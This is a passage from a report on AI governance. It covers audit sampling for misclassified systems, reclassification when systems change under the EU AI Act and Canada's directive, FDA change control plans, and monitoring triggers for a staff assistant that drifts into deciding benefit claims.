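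If an audit of 59 systems finds none misplaced, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the tier is misplaced, which in a tier of 2,000 could still be almost 100 systems. Finding three would suggest a rate of about 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. An audit of this size can show whether an organisation has a serious problem, but it won't measure the problem precisely.

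The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every misplaced system they examine. If they recognise only half, a sample of 59 has a 78% chance of exposing one, and they would need a sample of 119 to get back to 95%. Auditors who only reread the original form are likely to miss many misplaced systems, because a misleading description misleads them too. Auditors should see the system in use and ask the staff how they use its output.

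Audits on this scale are better at measuring under-classification than at deterring it. In a tier of 2,000, a sample of 59 gives each system a 3% chance of selection. On a purely financial calculation, a company that saves €200,000 by staying in the low tier would need to expect a penalty of nearly €7 million before the risk outweighed the saving. Auditors can increase the chance of selecting suspicious cases by adding a second sample of systems that use personal data or scored just below a cut-off. They should report the two samples separately, because the second would overstate the error rate for the whole tier.

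Auditors who sample only from the list of classified systems will miss any system that nobody classified or that a department decided was not AI, however large the sample is. They should therefore also sample from purchasing records and inventories of installed software, and check whether each system should have been classified. For example, a spreadsheet tool that helps officers decide visa applications would appear in such an inventory even if the department did not consider it AI.

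## Reclassifying systems when they change

A system's classification can be correct at launch and wrong a year later, even if the rules stay the same. The vendor may replace the model, so last year's tests no longer cover the software in use. It may add tools, so an assistant that could only draft letters can now send them. An employer may start using software for hiring shop assistants to fill every job it advertises, which affects new groups of people. Officers who checked every output in the first month may check hardly any by the twelfth. An incident may also reveal a harm nobody foresaw, which means the classification was wrong from the start.

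New models, tools and users are usually recorded in documents such as release notes and contracts, but people paying less attention to a system goes unrecorded unless someone measures it. The AI Act mainly covers changes to a system or its purpose.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

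The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, and it gives a new operating system as an example. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but do not override its articles, so a provider has a good argument against reassessment if it can show that a new operating system does not affect compliance.

Schnurr describes a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. Other changes are harder to judge:

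- The retailer uses the software for all its jobs.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications.
- It lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu.
- The vendor switches to a newer language model.

Whether a change requires reassessment often depends on how much the initial assessment covered. A provider can pay for a broad assessment at the start and make many later changes without reassessment, or save money at first and reassess more often. The extension to all jobs looks like a new purpose, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the context of use, and a tool assessed for shop assistants would now rank finance directors. But Schnurr regards it as unsettled how far a use can expand within one Annex III entry before the change is substantial. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, and the Commission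 was still preparing them in June 2026.

### Who becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways for a customer or other third party to take on the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

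The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. The retailer would therefore have to show that software it did not write meets the high-risk requirements.

Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, and supply documentation and access for testing. Providers that breach this duty can now be fined, according to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use. But Schnurr points out that a separate duty on companies that supply components for high-risk systems has no such exception, so a supplier that forbade high-risk use might still have to help.

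Schnurr also finds no direct duty for the new provider to tell the original provider about a modification. The original provider could therefore keep updating a system without knowing that another company has become responsible for it.

### Systems already on the market

The rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market before then is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* also sets a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components that were in service before 2 August 2027 in the EU's own large-scale databases, such as those for visas and borders.

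Article 111 mentions only changes in design. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 177* adds changes in intended purpose and treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. On that reading, a company that sells the system for a new purpose loses the exemption even if the code stays the same.

The exemption gives providers a reason not to improve old systems. Suppose a vendor discovers in 2029 that its exempt CV-ranking tool undervalues people who took time off to care for relatives. The tool stays exempt if the vendor leaves the fault alone, but retraining the model could count as a significant change and make all the high-risk requirements apply. Discrimination law would still apply, but applicants would first have to find out about the fault. Tools that rely on another company's hosted model are harder to keep unchanged, because model companies retire old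 versions.

### Canada's reassessment schedule

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the design stage and again before launch, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. It sets no fixed interval, but suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many clients, work in a fast-changing environment or are rated Level III or IV. Because the level affects the schedule, a system rated too low may wait longer for the review that would correct its rating.

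The Government of Canada's examples of significant changes include better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients, and use for another service, even if a different department runs it. Routine maintenance, security patches and moving a system unchanged to cloud hosting do not count, and retraining counts only if it significantly affects what the system can do. These examples would settle the retailer's first question, since extending a tool to new applicants changes who it affects.

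### What scheduled and event-driven reviews miss

If a system is reviewed once a year, a change that happens at a random time goes unexamined for six months on average. In that time, an agency that decides 50,000 claims a year would decide about 25,000 under an outdated classification. Scheduled reviews can also become a formality in which staff copy last year's answers.

Event-driven reviews start sooner, but only if someone recognises the event and reports it. The people best placed to do so would often have to do the extra work themselves. These reviews can also miss gradual change. Suppose an agency investigates any update that raises the rate of wrongful refusals by at least 0.5 percentage points, and each monthly update raises it by 0.2 points. No update triggers a review, yet after two years the rate is 4.8 points higher. The agency can prevent this by comparing each version with the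 last one it assessed in full, rather than with the previous month's.

Schnurr suggests that the EU could require a periodic check of whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to the compliance burden. The burden would be modest if providers kept the original test results and reran the same tests.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device when it authorises the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the planned changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

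For example, a plan for software that detects eye disease in photographs from one type of camera could let the manufacturer add a second camera if the software still detects at least 90% of cases in a new set of images. If it detects only 85%, the manufacturer cannot release the change under the plan.

The AI Act similarly does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the provider planned them in the initial conformity assessment. Recital 128 applies this to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined and assessed the changes beforehand. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but most Annex III providers assess their own systems, so they would in effect approve their own plans. A provider could then write a plan so broad that almost no update would count as a substantial modification.

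Change control plans suit a model that does one measurable task and receives new data of the same kind. They are harder to write for general-purpose language models, because a new version can change thousands of behaviours that nobody can list in advance. A deployer could specify tests that every new version must pass, which would work for reading incomes from payslips but much less well for open-ended advice. Even good tests become less reliable with repeated use. If a vendor tries ten inadequate versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. The deployer should add fresh test cases regularly, and treat new tools or permissions as outside the plan.

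An update can also follow its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's software scores patients' risk before surgery, and a separate alarm system on the ward uses the score to set its sensitivity. The vendor recalibrates the score within its plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm's developers tested it with the old scores, so the unchanged alarm may now perform worse. A plan should list the other systems that use the software's output and require testing them too.

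### A staff assistant that begins to decide claims

Suppose a benefits agency buys a general assistant to answer staff questions about leave, expenses and office procedures. The vendor's terms and marketing rule out using it for decisions about benefits, and the agency correctly puts the assistant in its lowest tier. By spring, officers are asking it to explain the income rules. By summer, they are pasting in claimants' letters and asking whether the person qualifies. By autumn, some are copying its answers into their decisions, although nobody has changed the software or approved the new use.

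In the EU, deciding eligibility for public benefits is an Annex III use, and evaluating individual claims rules out an exemption. It is less clear whether the agency has become the provider. Schnurr notes that Article 25 fits deliberate changes of purpose better than staff's everyday habits, and that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. The agency's case that it is still only a deployer weakens once its managers know about the practice and let it continue, because they have then accepted the new purpose.

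Canada's directive is clearer. It excludes a chatbot that directs clients to government websites but covers one that officers use to recommend a course of action. If a department's chatbot moved from the first use to the second, the department would need an impact assessment, regardless of who started the new use.

The agency should suspend this use while it decides what to do. It could ban the use permanently, block claim numbers and give officers a search tool for the rules. Or it could classify the assistant as a decision system and carry out the assurance for that tier, though it may have to do so without the vendor's documents because the vendor ruled out this use. Either way, it should recheck the claims officers have already decided with the assistant's help.

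### Triggers and actions

The agency could have noticed the change months earlier if it had set measurable triggers at launch. The numbers below are examples, and each organisation would need to set its own.

| Measure | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about live claims | Any in a random monthly sample of 300 | Suspend the use, then ban it or classify it |
| Answers accepted unedited | More than 95% for two months | Test officers with practice files that contain known errors; if they miss most, classify the system as if it decided alone |
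| People affected | 50% more than at the last classification, or any new group | Repeat the classification and the bias tests |
| Complaints | 30 in a month, when 20 is normal | Examine the complaints and recheck a sample of files within two weeks |
| Serious incidents | One | Stop the use and reclassify before resuming |
| New model, tool or permission | Any | Rerun the original tests; reclassify before release if the system can do something new |

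If 1% of questions concern live claims, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The agency would need to keep logs of staff questions and tell staff that it reads some of them.

A high acceptance rate may only mean that the assistant is usually right, so the agency should compare the rate with the assistant's accuracy. If 95% of answers are correct and officers accept 99% unedited, they accept at least four of every five wrong answers. Human review then provides little protection, even if the manual requires it.

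The complaint trigger has to allow for chance. If complaints arrive independently at an average of 20 a month, a month with 30 or more will occur by chance about once every four years. A trigger of 25 would go off about twice a year even if the underlying complaint rate stayed the same. If the number of decisions varies, the agency should count complaints per 1,000 decisions instead.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Triggers like these would fit well in that template, but the template would not apply to an assistant that everyone still believes is low-risk.

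### Moving a system down a tier

Systems should also be able to move to a lower tier. In the earlier example of an organisation with 1,000 review hours, each high-risk system received 50. Five systems that no longer belonged in the top tier would use a quarter of the organisation's hours.

Schnurr notes that, under the AI Act's definition, a substantial modification can move a system out of the high-risk tier as well as into it. If the provider of school admissions software removes the feature that ranks children, the software may again qualify for the exemption for procedural tasks. In Canada, a department can lower a system's level only by completing a new impact assessment with updated information.

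Good reasons to lower a system's tier are that the provider has removed a dangerous function, that the system now affects far fewer people, or that tests have resolved an unknown that had raised its score. A year without incidents is a poor reason, because the higher tier's safeguards may have prevented them. In Canada, a human must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II, so a department should check how often officers corrected a system before moving it down to Level II.

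An organisation should move a system up a tier provisionally as soon as a trigger goes off, since waiting exposes people to harm. It should move a system down only after the change that lowers its risk is live and someone outside the team has confirmed it. Separate thresholds for moving up and down prevent systems from switching back and forth. For example, a system might move up when it affects 10,000 people a year and down only when that number falls below 8,000. The triggers should stay in place after a system moves down, because a vendor can restore a removed feature in the next update.
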